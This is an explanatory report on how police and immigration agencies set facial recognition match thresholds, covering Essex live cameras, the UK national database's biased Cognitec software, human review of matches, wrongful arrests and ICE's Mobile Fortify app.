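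If 100,000 people pass the cameras and 50 of them are on the watchlist, lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 finds about one more person (0.85) and adds about 230 false alerts. This assumes that both figures for the change are in percentage points. In those terms, the advice sounds obviously right.

But the 0.23-point rise appears to assume a watchlist of 180,000 images. The laboratory doesn't list a result for a threshold of 51. With 180,000 images, its false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 0.17% at 55 and 0.52% at 50, so a rise of 0.23 points by 51 fits well. With 18,000 images, the rate is only about 0.05% even at 50, so it can't have risen by 0.23 points. Essex's watchlists average 2,000 images. Scaling the false alerts to the length of the watchlist, as the laboratory does, changes the trade-off considerably.

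| Images on watchlist | Extra people found | Extra false alerts | False alerts per extra person found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180,000 | 0.85 | 230 | 270 |
| 18,000 | 0.85 | 23 | 27 |
| 2,000 | 0.85 | 2.6 | 3 |

With a list the size of Essex's, choosing a threshold of 55 over 51 means treating a missed person as less than about three times as bad as a false alert. Raising the threshold to 60 would miss about 1.3 more of the 50 people and avoid about 1.3 false alerts. Someone who prefers 55 to both 51 and 60 is therefore treating a missed person as between one and three times as bad as a false alert. That seems low for a list that includes suspects in robberies and serious sexual offences, especially as the adviser's stated reason for not setting a higher threshold was the danger of missing such people.

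The example may make a threshold of 51 look better than it is, because a typical crowd of 100,000 probably includes fewer than 50 listed people. Essex's 350 correct alerts from 2.59 million faces come to about 14 per 100,000. Depending on whether the laboratory's or Cambridge's detection rate is right, that implies 15 to 27 listed people passing, and six to ten false alerts for each extra person found. But the 1.7-point gain comes from a test in which the system already found nearly nine people in ten. Where it finds only half, as in Chelmsford, a lower threshold might find many more, and the replayed footage from Southend also suggests this.

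There is still a reasonable case for a threshold of 55. A false alert can lead to an officer stopping an innocent person, and the laboratory's evidence suggests that person would often be Black. But comparing 1.7 with 0.23 doesn't support that threshold for a list of 2,000. Essex's website also mixes up list sizes. It puts the chance of a false alert at "less than 0.2%" and equates this with fewer than one per 57,000 faces (about 0.002%), but the first figure is for the list of 180,000 images and the second is for a list of 1,800.

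### Back on the street at 55

Essex kept the threshold of 55 it had used since August 2024. In its April policy, Essex Police (2026) cites the laboratory, Cambridge and the scientific adviser together as having established that 55 "maintains equitable performance", but Cambridge had found a statistically significant disparity at 55 and suggested a lower threshold. The force did make other changes. Corsight adjusted the algorithm to reduce the disparity in recognition, the system now rejects watchlist photographs with faces less than 100 pixels wide, and officers will conduct a quarterly review of the ethnicity, age and gender of the people they stop.

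Deployments resumed the same month. According to Corsight figures reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, the first 22 deployments scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, 57 arrests and no false matches. At the laboratory's rate, there would have been about eight false alerts. That rate may be too high for Essex, since it is based on those seven false alerts, or the new image filters may be working. Some errors may also be going uncounted, because the deployment figures on Essex Police's website list one incorrect intervention on a day with no recorded incorrect alerts.

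## What happened when British police raised the threshold on their national database?

Essex chose a threshold for its own cameras, but the Police National Database, which most British police use to search for a face after the event, applies one threshold to every force. In the autumn of 2024, police chiefs raised that threshold because the software was biased, then restored the old one the next month.

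The database holds about 19 million photographs that police took of people in custody. Forces search it about 25,000 times a month, using software from the company Cognitec. The Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) told Parliament in a written answer, *Police: Biometrics*, that her department buys the software but issues no guidance on thresholds. A chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates national policing policy.

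### A month at the higher setting

Jones said in an earlier answer that the Home Office saw the first signs of bias in March 2024, when the National Physical Laboratory shared its early findings. Police chiefs learned of the problem in September. Wilding and Boffey, citing the council's documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for images of women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The council ordered the threshold raised to a level that significantly reduced the bias.

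The share of searches that produced possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now returned "results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month. In its documents, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and gender, but described a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

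Ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024, but the public did not learn of it until December 2025, when the Home Office published the laboratory's test. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) shows that the data protection regulator had found out only the week before.

According to DESIblitz, the council's lead for the database later said that police chiefs had not taken the decision lightly and had made it to protect the public from people who could cause harm. The decision was a judgement about whether missed matches or false matches are worse. Whether it was a good one depends on how many real matches the higher threshold missed and how many false ones it removed.

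### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory tested Cognitec's software with photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. It mixed their pictures into a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who weren't.

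With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It was much less reliable when the person was not in the database, as measured by the false positive identification rate (FPIR). The last four columns give this rate by the group of the person in the searched image.

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
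| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 0.80, nearly all of the false matches for Black people came from searches for women, since the rate for Black men was only 0.4%. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for people over 41 (0.1%).

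A very high threshold produces a different inequality. At 0.90 the software made no false matches, but it missed 17% of the Black men who were in the database and only 1% of the Asian men. On these images, 0.85 looks like a sensible compromise. At that threshold the software found 97.4% of the people it should have found, and false matches were so rare that the laboratory could not establish a difference between groups.

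A false match in a retrospective search can make someone in the database a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with, whereas a false alert in live use affects the person walking past the camera. The wrongly matched person in a retrospective search usually belongs to the same group as the person in the searched image.

### Why the imbalance grows as the errors fall

Raising the threshold reduced false matches for every group, but by different proportions. At 0.70, a search for an absent Black woman was about 5 times as likely to return a false match as a search for an absent white woman. At 0.75 it was 12 times as likely, and at 0.80 almost 100 times. Over the same range, false matches per 1,000 searches for absent Black women fell from 716 to 99.

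This happens because only the upper tail of the scores passes the threshold. Suppose the scores between strangers follow a bell curve in each of two groups, with the same spread, but the second group's average is half a standard deviation higher. With a threshold one standard deviation above the first group's average, 16% of the first group's scores pass and 31% of the second's, about twice the rate. With the threshold three standard deviations above that average, 0.13% and 0.62% pass, nearly five times the rate. Raising the threshold shrinks the gap between the groups from 15 percentage points to half a point but more than doubles the ratio.

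So the police chiefs could correctly say that the higher threshold reduces the impact of bias, even though the National Physical Laboratory found that the relative imbalance grows. For someone in the database, the absolute rate matters more, because it determines how likely they are to appear in a stranger's search results. The "almost 100 times" ratio is accurate and alarming, but lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 because of it alone would make things far worse for Black women.

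The mix of people that police search for also affects who ends up on the lists. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 as if that mix had matched national arrest figures. The share of searches for people not in the database that returned a false match dropped from about a third to 13%, because most of the people arrested are white men, for whom the software makes fewer errors. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests in that calculation but about 9% of the people the software wrongly ranked first. White men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of those wrongly ranked first.

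### What one step on the scale costs

The test results allow a rough estimate of how each change in the threshold affects a month's 25,000 searches, assuming that in half of them the person isn't in the database.

| Threshold lowered | Extra correct matches | Extra searches with only false matches | False per extra correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 0.90 to 0.85 | 690 | 25 | 0.04 |
| From 0.85 to 0.80 | 200 | 310 | 1.6 |
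| From 0.80 to 0.75 | 60 | 1,300 | 21 |
| From 0.75 to 0.70 | 40 | 2,400 | 65 |

Almost anyone would find the first reduction in the threshold worthwhile, but lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75 makes sense only if losing a correct match is at least 21 times as bad as sending an officer a list of wrong faces. That may be true for a murder, especially if the officer spots the mistakes. It is harder to defend for a stolen bicycle, but a single national threshold applies to both.

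If most suspects have never been in custody, assuming that half the searches have a true match makes the lower thresholds look better than they are. If only one search in ten had a true match, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 would add about 12 correct matches and 2,300 searches that return false matches.

The real totals could also be very different because the test photographs were sharp and mostly showed the face from the front, whereas an image from a shop camera may be dark, blurred or taken from above. Poor images change the scores, so the National Physical Laboratory notes that the threshold may need adjusting for the images police use.

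The size of the database could matter even more. The national database has about 19 million images, roughly 100 times as many as the 180,000 in the test. If false matches from Cognitec's software increase with database size in the usual way, the FPIR of 2.7% in the test would rise to about 94% on the national database. The laboratory didn't test whether they increase this way.

Outsiders also don't know which row of the table applies. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold is in use. The government's *Summary* (2025) of the test puts the true positive identification rate (TPIR) at the operational setting at over 99%. In the laboratory's results, the rate was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and higher only at lower thresholds, which suggests a setting of about 0.80 or below, though nobody has confirmed this.

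### Lost leads or fewer mistakes?

The percentages don't separate correct possible matches from wrong ones, so the fall from 56% to 14% may or may not have been a disaster for detectives. Two hypothetical sets of results from 100 searches fit the figures equally well.

| | Few suspects in the database, good images | Many suspects in the database, poor images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches with a true match present | 15 | 50 |
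| Correct matches before | 15 | 45 |
| False matches only, before | 41 | 11 |
| Correct matches after | 14 | 14 |
| False matches only, after | 0 | 0 |

In the first account, the police lose one correct match by raising the threshold and avoid 41 misleading results. In the second, they lose 31 correct matches, more than two thirds of the total, and the forces' complaints are justified.

The laboratory's test seems to favour the first account, because even at a threshold of 0.90 the software found nearly 92% of the people it should have found. If it did as well on real images, a return rate of 14% would mean that no more than about 15% of searches had a true match, and that almost all the matches that disappeared were false. But real images are worse than the laboratory's. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* describes an official review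 which found that a sizeable portion of the custody images Scottish police collected between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for forensic face recognition. When either photograph is poor, a true match scores lower, and a higher threshold is more likely to remove it. So forces probably lost some real leads, though nobody can calculate how many from the published figures.

It is also unclear what the police chiefs counted as a "potential match". It could be any face that scores above the threshold, or only one that a trained operator has judged plausible. The fall would be more worrying in the second case, because an operator would already have rejected the obvious mistakes. The Scottish figure of 2% is so far below 56% that the two probably measure different things.

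More recent data don't settle this. *Facial recognition technology* (Candelario, 2026), an article for the software vendor CaraComp, cites police inspectors' figures for the year to March 2026. Forces ran 291,341 retrospective searches, and 74% returned at least one possible match, well above the 56% from before the reversal. Forces may have submitted better images, or the inspectors may have counted differently. The higher rate would be an improvement only if the possible matches were correct.

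Police could have tested the forces' complaint by taking a sample of solved cases in which a search had led to the right person, rerunning the images at the higher threshold, and counting how many of those people still appeared. Essex did something similar when it replayed its footage from Southend. Police could also have rerun a sample of searches that had led investigators to someone innocent, and counted how many of those mistakes the higher threshold prevented. The passages that Wilding and Boffey quote from the council's documents describe the drop in possible matches and the forces' dissatisfaction, but include neither comparison.

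### The argument for going back

The police case starts with the crimes these searches help to solve. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a Home Office factsheet, cites Craig Walters, who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. South Wales Police searched images from security cameras and arrested him within 48 hours, and he was sentenced to life in prison. The factsheet also credits retrospective searches with identifying 127 suspects in the disorder of August 2024. It doesn't give the scores of those matches, so readers can't tell whether a higher threshold would have hidden any of them. Some forces also have their own search systems.

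Police also rely on people to check the results. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then reviews any match the operator confirms. Officers must treat the match as intelligence and look for other evidence before they act. If those checks work, a false match takes up a few minutes of staff time, while a missed one may leave a violent offender unidentified. The expected-cost rule then supports a low threshold. After the bias came to light, the police chiefs reissued the training and guidance for these checks. As of November 2025, forces had not reported to them any wrongful arrests resulting from searches on the database.

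That last fact is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Wilding and Boffey point out, nobody knows how many people police questioned after a wrong match. Those questioned may never learn that a face search was the reason. Retrospective facial recognition was also implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026, according to Russell Webster. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that, later that year, police inspectors found some investigators didn't know the results were not evidence.

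Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, commented on the reversal to Wilding and Boffey. He asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and said wrong matches waste police time as well as harming the people identified.

The word "convenience" understates the police argument, because a missed match can mean failing to identify a rapist. But his question is a good one, and the laboratory's test partly answers it. With clear photographs, Cognitec's software remains useful at 0.85, where it produces very few false matches for any group. If forces did find it useless at the higher threshold, it probably performs badly on the images they give it. In that case, police chiefs had two bad options, and the lower threshold put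 more of the harm on women, young people and ethnic minorities who had once been in custody.

### The replacement

Better software can ease that choice, and the Home Office has bought some from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and photographs as the Cognitec test. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale, the software found the right person in all 3,513 searches and returned nobody in the searches for people who weren't in the photographs. On this evidence it is better than Cognitec's at every setting, so police can prefer it without deciding which error is worse.

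The threshold still matters. At a threshold of 2,010, about 5% of searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match, and the rate was higher for people in their twenties than for people over 41. At 7,727, the software found 97.4% of the Asian people in the database but only 92.5% of the Black people, and 90.2% of the Black women. The Home Office describes the algorithm as proven to be without bias, but the laboratory's finding of no differences applied only to good photographs and one range of thresholds.

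Even with no false matches in about 3,900 searches, the true FPIR could be as high as about 0.08% if the searches were independent, and it could be somewhat higher because the images came from only 401 people. That rate would be negligible with 180,000 images. But if errors grew in proportion to the number of comparisons, a database of 19 million would produce a false match in about 8% of searches for people who aren't in it. The real rate may be far lower, but the police will need to measure it on their own images before they choose a threshold.

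The new algorithm has been slow to reach police forces. In December 2025, the Home Office expected operational testing early in 2026. In March, Jones told Parliament that police would test the new service "in the coming months", as part of a £26 million national system. By November, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said forces would start adopting the algorithm "from next year". More than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias, forces were still waiting for the software meant to remove it.

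## Does human checking make a low threshold safe?

British police chiefs relied on trained staff to catch the software's mistakes when they restored the lower threshold on their national database. Police elsewhere also say a face match is only a lead, which a person checks before officers act. Some use no threshold at all.

### Low thresholds and no thresholds

Amazon's image recognition service, Rekognition, is the best-known example. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) loaded it with 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched them for every member of Congress. At Amazon's default threshold of 80%, the software wrongly matched 28 members to people in the photographs, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems*.

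An Amazon spokesperson replied that 80% was fine for "hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people, and that the company advised police to use at least 95%. Matt Wood, a manager in Amazon's cloud business, recommended 99%. The product's default was 80%, so a police department that never changed the settings would be using a lower threshold than either recommendation.

The 28 members falsely matched were about 5% of Congress, and the error rate was roughly one false match per 470,000 comparisons. Amazon reran the test at a 99% threshold on a database 30 times as large and found no false matches. If it had kept the default threshold, and errors had grown with the database in the usual way, about 80% of Congress would have matched a stranger. The rerun did not show how many true matches the higher threshold would miss. Nasir Memon, a computer scientist at New York University, told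 Route Fifty that a person could defeat a system with such a high setting by slightly changing their appearance.

The ACLU tested the software alone, so police could fairly answer that an examiner would have rejected most of the 28 pairs of photographs. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition, relied on its deputies to make this check. It told the news site Gizmodo in 2019 that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold, so the software always returned a closest match, even if the suspect wasn't in the database.

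Delhi's police reportedly use a threshold to decide how much checking a match needs. In response to a 2022 information request from the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, they said they treated matches above 80% similarity as positive and lower ones as false positives that needed corroborating evidence. A face below the cut-off can therefore still lead to an investigation, and police may check a lookalike less carefully at 81% than at 79%.

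Police are sometimes right to set no threshold. NIST's Grother told Route Fifty that they can set it to "pretty much of zero" if several investigators have time to examine the candidates. His example was the 2018 shooting at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper in Maryland, where the suspect wouldn't give his name and a search of the state's database quickly identified him. But police were already holding that man, so they could take a good photograph and check any name the software suggested. With a blurred still from a shop, they have neither advantage, and the culprit may not be in the database.

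### How well do people compare strangers' faces?

Most people recognise their friends easily, even in bad photographs, and this probably makes them overconfident about matching strangers. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White and colleagues (2015) tested people on a system that screens passport applications for identity fraud. The software searched a large database of passport photographs and produced a list of candidates. Participants had to find the applicant in the list or decide that the applicant wasn't there. They were wrong more than half the time for adults and more than 60% of the time for children. Some of those errors were missed matches, so the figures don't show what share of the picks were strangers.

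Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points but still made many mistakes. Practice alone evidently isn't enough, perhaps because an officer who approves a false match rarely finds out.

The task is so hard partly because the software has already discarded millions of faces that look nothing like the applicant and kept the ones that do. A better algorithm or a larger database can make the remaining strangers look even more like the applicant. An examiner who rejects 99% of random strangers may therefore reject far fewer of the strangers on a candidate list.

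In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips and colleagues (2018) gave 184 people 20 difficult pairs of photographs. When a pair showed two different people, students were fully confident that they were the same person about 7% of the time. Professional facial examiners made this mistake about 1% of the time, but they had up to three months and could use their normal tools. Combining one examiner's judgement with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' judgements. This is good evidence for expert review, but the experts had a lot of training and plenty of time.

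The software's answer also influences reviewers. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how alike pairs of faces were. Some first saw a label saying that a computer or another person had judged the pair the same or different. The labels changed, by a full step on the rating scale, how alike two faces had to look before volunteers called them a match. They didn't make volunteers any worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones.

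The label changed the volunteers' own threshold for a match. A police department that sets no threshold in its software still has one, because each examiner has to decide how much likeness is enough. That threshold is unwritten, differs between examiners, and probably drops when the software presents a face as its best match.

### Two reviewers or a higher threshold?

How the review is arranged can matter a lot. In an invented example, detectives run 1,000 searches, and 300 of the suspects are in the database. With no threshold, one examiner correctly identifies 80% of those 300, but also picks a lookalike in 30% of the other 700 searches.

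The department could add a second examiner who sees the first one's answer and confirms 95% of the correct picks and 80% of the wrong ones. Or it could add one who doesn't see that answer and confirms 80% of the correct picks and 30% of the wrong ones. Third, it could keep one examiner and add a threshold that removes 90% of the lists for absent suspects and 10% of the lists that include the suspect. This threshold is assumed to be much less effective than Cognitec's 0.80 was in the laboratory, to allow for poor images. The examiner then picks a lookalike in 60% of the remaining searches for absent suspects, since those contain the closest lookalikes.

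| Arrangement | Right person | Wrong person | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One examiner, no threshold | 240 | 210 | 53% |
| Second examiner sees the first answer | 228 | 168 | 58% |
| Second examiner works blind | 192 | 63 | 75% |
| Threshold, then one examiner | 216 | 42 | 84% |

A second examiner who knows the first examiner's answer adds little. One who doesn't know it removes 147 wrong identifications but also loses 48 correct ones, so requiring two people to agree involves the same kind of trade-off as raising the threshold. These figures overstate the benefit of blind review, because the second examiner is more likely to misjudge a face that the first misjudged than most other faces.

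With these numbers, the threshold does better than the blind examiner on both counts, and staff review 340 lists instead of 1,000. Very poor images could reverse that result, so the department would need to test both arrangements on its own cases.

### Three arrests

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop, even though several people had looked at his picture first. State police had run a dim still from the shop's camera through face recognition. According to the ACLU, which represented Williams, an old driving licence photograph of him came ninth on the candidate list. An analyst picked it out anyway. Detroit police then put it in a photo line-up for a security contractor who had seen the footage but not the theft, and she chose Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

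In the Jacksonville-area case behind the ACLU complaint, the software scored Mr Dillon's photograph at 93%. Witnesses also picked him from a photo line-up, but prosecutors later dropped the case. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames police for treating candidates as probable cause instead of investigating them independently.

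A 93% score doesn't mean a 93% chance that Dillon was the culprit, because that chance depends on how often strangers score that high. Suppose the database holds 10 million people, including the real culprit, who also scores at least 93%. If one pair of strangers in a million scores that high, about ten innocent people will too, and each of the 11 has about a 9% chance of being the culprit. If only one pair in a billion does, the chance is about 99%. An officer who doesn't know the rate can't tell which case applies. And if the culprit isn't in the database, everyone who scores 93% is innocent. Dillon also lived more than 300 miles away, which should have further lowered the odds that he was the culprit.

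Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating bank fraud when a face search led them to Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. According to the television station WDAY, a detective checked the match by comparing the suspect with Lipps's driving licence and social media photographs, and wrote that her facial features, body type and hair appeared to fit. Officers arrested her in July 2025, and she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before Fargo police collected her. Her bank records showed that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and the authorities dropped the case that December.

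The detective's check was weak because it used the same information as the software. When a search finds someone who looks like the suspect, more photographs of that person will tend to confirm the resemblance. The bank records, which were independent of her face, cleared her.

Photo line-ups have the same problem. Suppose a witness looks at six photographs and would pick the real culprit 60% of the time. If police found an innocent suspect through a car's number plate, he probably doesn't look much like the culprit, and a guessing witness would pick him one time in six. A guilty suspect is then 3.6 times as likely to be picked as an innocent one. But if a face search selected an innocent suspect from millions of people because he resembles the culprit, the witness might pick him 50% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.2, so the identification adds almost no evidence of guilt.

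This also shows that a police department promises little when it says it never arrests on a match alone. A spokesperson for the New York Police Department (NYPD) told Amsterdam News (2025) that its officers "cannot and will never make an arrest solely using" the technology. Yet in April 2025, after a face search and a photo line-up, the department arrested Trevis Williams (no relation to Robert) over an indecent exposure in Manhattan. He told CBS New York that he is 6 feet 2 inches tall and that police were looking for a man who was 5 feet 6. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* adds that he spent two days in custody, and that prosecutors continued the case even after his lawyers said they had evidence he was nowhere near the scene. Legal Aid, which defended him, counts seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in five years.

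### What inspectors found in November 2026

Individual arrests can't show how often human checking fails. Two official inspections, one in Britain and one in New York, examined routine checking, and their findings came out within a week of each other.

The British police inspectorate reviewed retrospective searches after the government asked it to examine safeguards against bias in the national database. It found that some investigators mistook results for evidence and some "didn't always carry out enough corroborative enquiries" before acting, as Bot Mutiny reports. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. Some users also searched with blurred images or images containing several faces, which human reviewers also struggle to assess.

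Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch said it was alarming that officers treated a match as evidence rather than, in Bot Mutiny's paraphrase, a probability score. She is right about the danger, but an officer who reads the score as a probability may repeat the mistake with the 93% match. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the police chiefs, said they remained committed to using the technology ethically and proportionately.

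In 2025 the inspectorate itself urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to run suitable images through the databases before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. That may solve more crimes, but it also adds searches in cases where police have run out of other leads. Reviewers will therefore see more lists, and investigators will have less evidence to test a match against. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's joint review found that Police Scotland had no policy specifically for retrospective image searches.

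New York's inspector general for the NYPD reported on 17 November that the department largely complied with the city's surveillance transparency law, but that its face recognition policies and procedures had weaknesses. The department's rules require a second team member to review a match and a supervisor to approve it before detectives receive it, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026). About a third of the Intelligence Division's searches reportedly went ahead without the supervisor's review.

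The number of unreviewed searches is less clear. The NYPD ran about 26,000 searches in 2025. *Biometrics* attributes them to the Facial Identification Section, a different unit from the one that skipped the checks, but still calculates that 8,700 went unreviewed. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), published five days earlier by the same vendor, attributes all 26,000 to the Intelligence Division. The 8,700 figure makes sense only if the Intelligence Division ran all 26,000. Neither article gives the number of wrong matches, so the missing reviews may have let through many errors or very few.

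Investigators also reportedly used photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for suspects, against department policy. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (Garvie, 2019) described an earlier case in which New York detectives thought a beer thief looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, searched with Harrelson's photograph and arrested someone from the results. In such a case, even a careful reviewer can't tell whether the candidate is the thief by comparing the candidate with Harrelson.

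Some searches may avoid the department's checks. The Legal Aid Society (2025) told the inspector general that the NYPD had searched outside its own photo repository, a step that requires approval from one of three senior officials. Amsterdam News reported that, in one case, emails showed a fire marshal had used Clearview AI, a private face search service, at a detective's request. Rules for one unit's software achieve little if an officer can ask someone at another agency to run the search.

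### What does review catch?

Trained reviewers reject many of the matches that software suggests. *How Facial Recognition Makes You Safer*, a 2019 *New York Times* article by James O'Neill, then New York's police commissioner, gives figures for 2018. The Facial Identification Section received 7,024 requests that year and returned possible matches in 1,851 of them, which led to 998 arrests. Detectives received no name in nearly three quarters of cases. If the software produced a list each time, as it does without a threshold, examiners must have rejected every lookalike on the list in thousands of cases.

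Those figures are the best argument for checking. They don't include how many of the 1,851 possible matches were correct, or how many of the rejected lists contained the culprit. O'Neill also wrote that he knew of no case in which a match had led New York police to falsely arrest someone, which would be harder to say now.

Robert Williams's June 2024 settlement with Detroit adds safeguards at the steps that failed in his case. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. They need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold such a line-up. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit cases since 2017 in which police used it to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

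The rule on line-ups is the important one, because a ban on arrests by match alone would not have helped Robert Williams, whom a contractor had identified, and probably not Trevis Williams either. But the rule may also stop Detroit police from pursuing a correct match when the only evidence is a victim's memory and a camera image. Under the expected-cost rule, that drawback is reasonable when the crime is the theft of a watch but much harder to accept when it is a rape.

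Lipps's case calls for a different safeguard, since the detective believed he had found corroboration. A department could require at least one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as a phone location, a bank record or a fingerprint, and make the investigator look for evidence that the suspect was somewhere else. It could also hide the scores and ranking from examiners, shuffle the candidates, and hide the first examiner's answer from the second examiner. The experiment by Howard and colleagues supports hiding earlier answers, although its volunteers weren't police examiners.

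Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, rejects the technology's use by police altogether. He writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that considers police face recognition too dangerous whether or not it is accurate. Better checking doesn't resolve this objection, because the objection is to the power to identify people as well as the risk of mistakes.

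A police department that has examiners check face recognition matches would still need to know how often they pick somebody when the right person isn't in the database. It could measure this by mixing test searches into their normal workload, using photographs of volunteers who aren't in the database, and counting how often examiners return a name. An examiner who returns a name in 2% of those searches can work safely with a much lower threshold than one who does so in 30%.

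## How do border and immigration agencies decide what counts as a match?

Border agencies use face recognition for verification and identification, which need very different thresholds. Verification is a one-to-one check of a claimed identity, as when a passport gate compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport. Identification is a database search to find out who someone is, like those the police run.

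At a passport gate, a false match lets an impostor through, while a false rejection usually sends an honest traveller to an officer who checks the passport by eye. In a search for people to detain, a false match can put an innocent person in custody. Raising the threshold therefore delays more honest travellers at the gate but protects innocent people in a search.

Error rates for one-to-one checks don't carry over to database searches either. EU rules allow a one-to-one check to accept one impostor in 2,000, which may be tolerable when the impostor gets one attempt in front of a border guard. In a search of 200 million photographs, the same rate would return about 100,000 strangers for every face searched.

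### Searching from a phone

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents have been running searches like this in the street since 2025, using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. The app sends a photograph of the person's face to a matching service run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP). If the service finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and search the government's largest biometric database. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* bases its description of these steps on an internal privacy document. Under that document, people can't decline a scan, and the government keeps every photograph for 15 years, including those that match nobody.

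*ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that when the app finds a match, the agent sees the person's biographical details and whether they have been ordered to leave the country. In a leaked email, ICE told officers to use the app on people whose identity they did not know. That makes it an identification tool, although the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees both agencies, describes its purpose as "confirming individuals' identities".

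It is hard to find out who chose the threshold, or what it is. ICE's entry for the app in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* gives no figure. CBP owns and operates the matching models, its vendor is NEC, and ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" them. ICE therefore detains people relying on a threshold it probably did not choose, in software it has not tested. WIRED reported in February 2026 that the threshold could be set by hand, or could vary with response time and the load on the system. If it does vary with load, whether a photograph produces a match might depend on how busy the system is, which has nothing to do with how bad a wrongful detention is.

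This setting is unusually important because the databases are so large. Cox (2025), in *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, describes an app that links State Department, CBP, FBI and state records. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) puts the total in the databases behind the app at 1.2 billion images, though a single scan may not search them all. Suppose the software falsely matches only one pair of strangers in ten billion, which is a thousand times better than the software in the example of the crowd of 50,000. If errors grow with database size as they usually do, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) would be about 2% with 200 million images and 11% with 1.2 billion.

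WIRED reported that ICE had used the app about 100,000 times by February 2026. If half of those scans were of people who were not in the database, a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 2% would mean the app matched about 1,000 people to a stranger, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 50. Nobody outside the government can tell which of these rates is closer to the app's actual rate.

Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, points out that photographs taken on the street with a phone are more likely to have the flaws that cause errors than those taken with CBP's equipment at the border. An agency that set its threshold using border photographs would need to test it again before using it on street photographs.

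### When a match is "definitive"

Representative Bennie Thompson, a Democrat from Mississippi, has said ICE officials described a match in the app as a "definitive" determination of someone's status, which an officer may trust even over a birth certificate. American police departments, at least officially, treat a match as a lead that needs confirming.

404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports a CBP official's testimony that agents scanned a detained woman's face twice during an immigration raid and the app returned two different names, both wrong. If each scan had a 0.1% chance of a false match, and the two were independent, this would happen to one person in a million. At 2%, it would happen to one in 2,500. The scans probably weren't independent, since bad light or an awkward angle can spoil both photographs. One incident can't establish an error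 rate, but it does make a very strict match threshold less likely. A single lookalike in the database probably doesn't explain both errors, because the same person would tend to come up each time.

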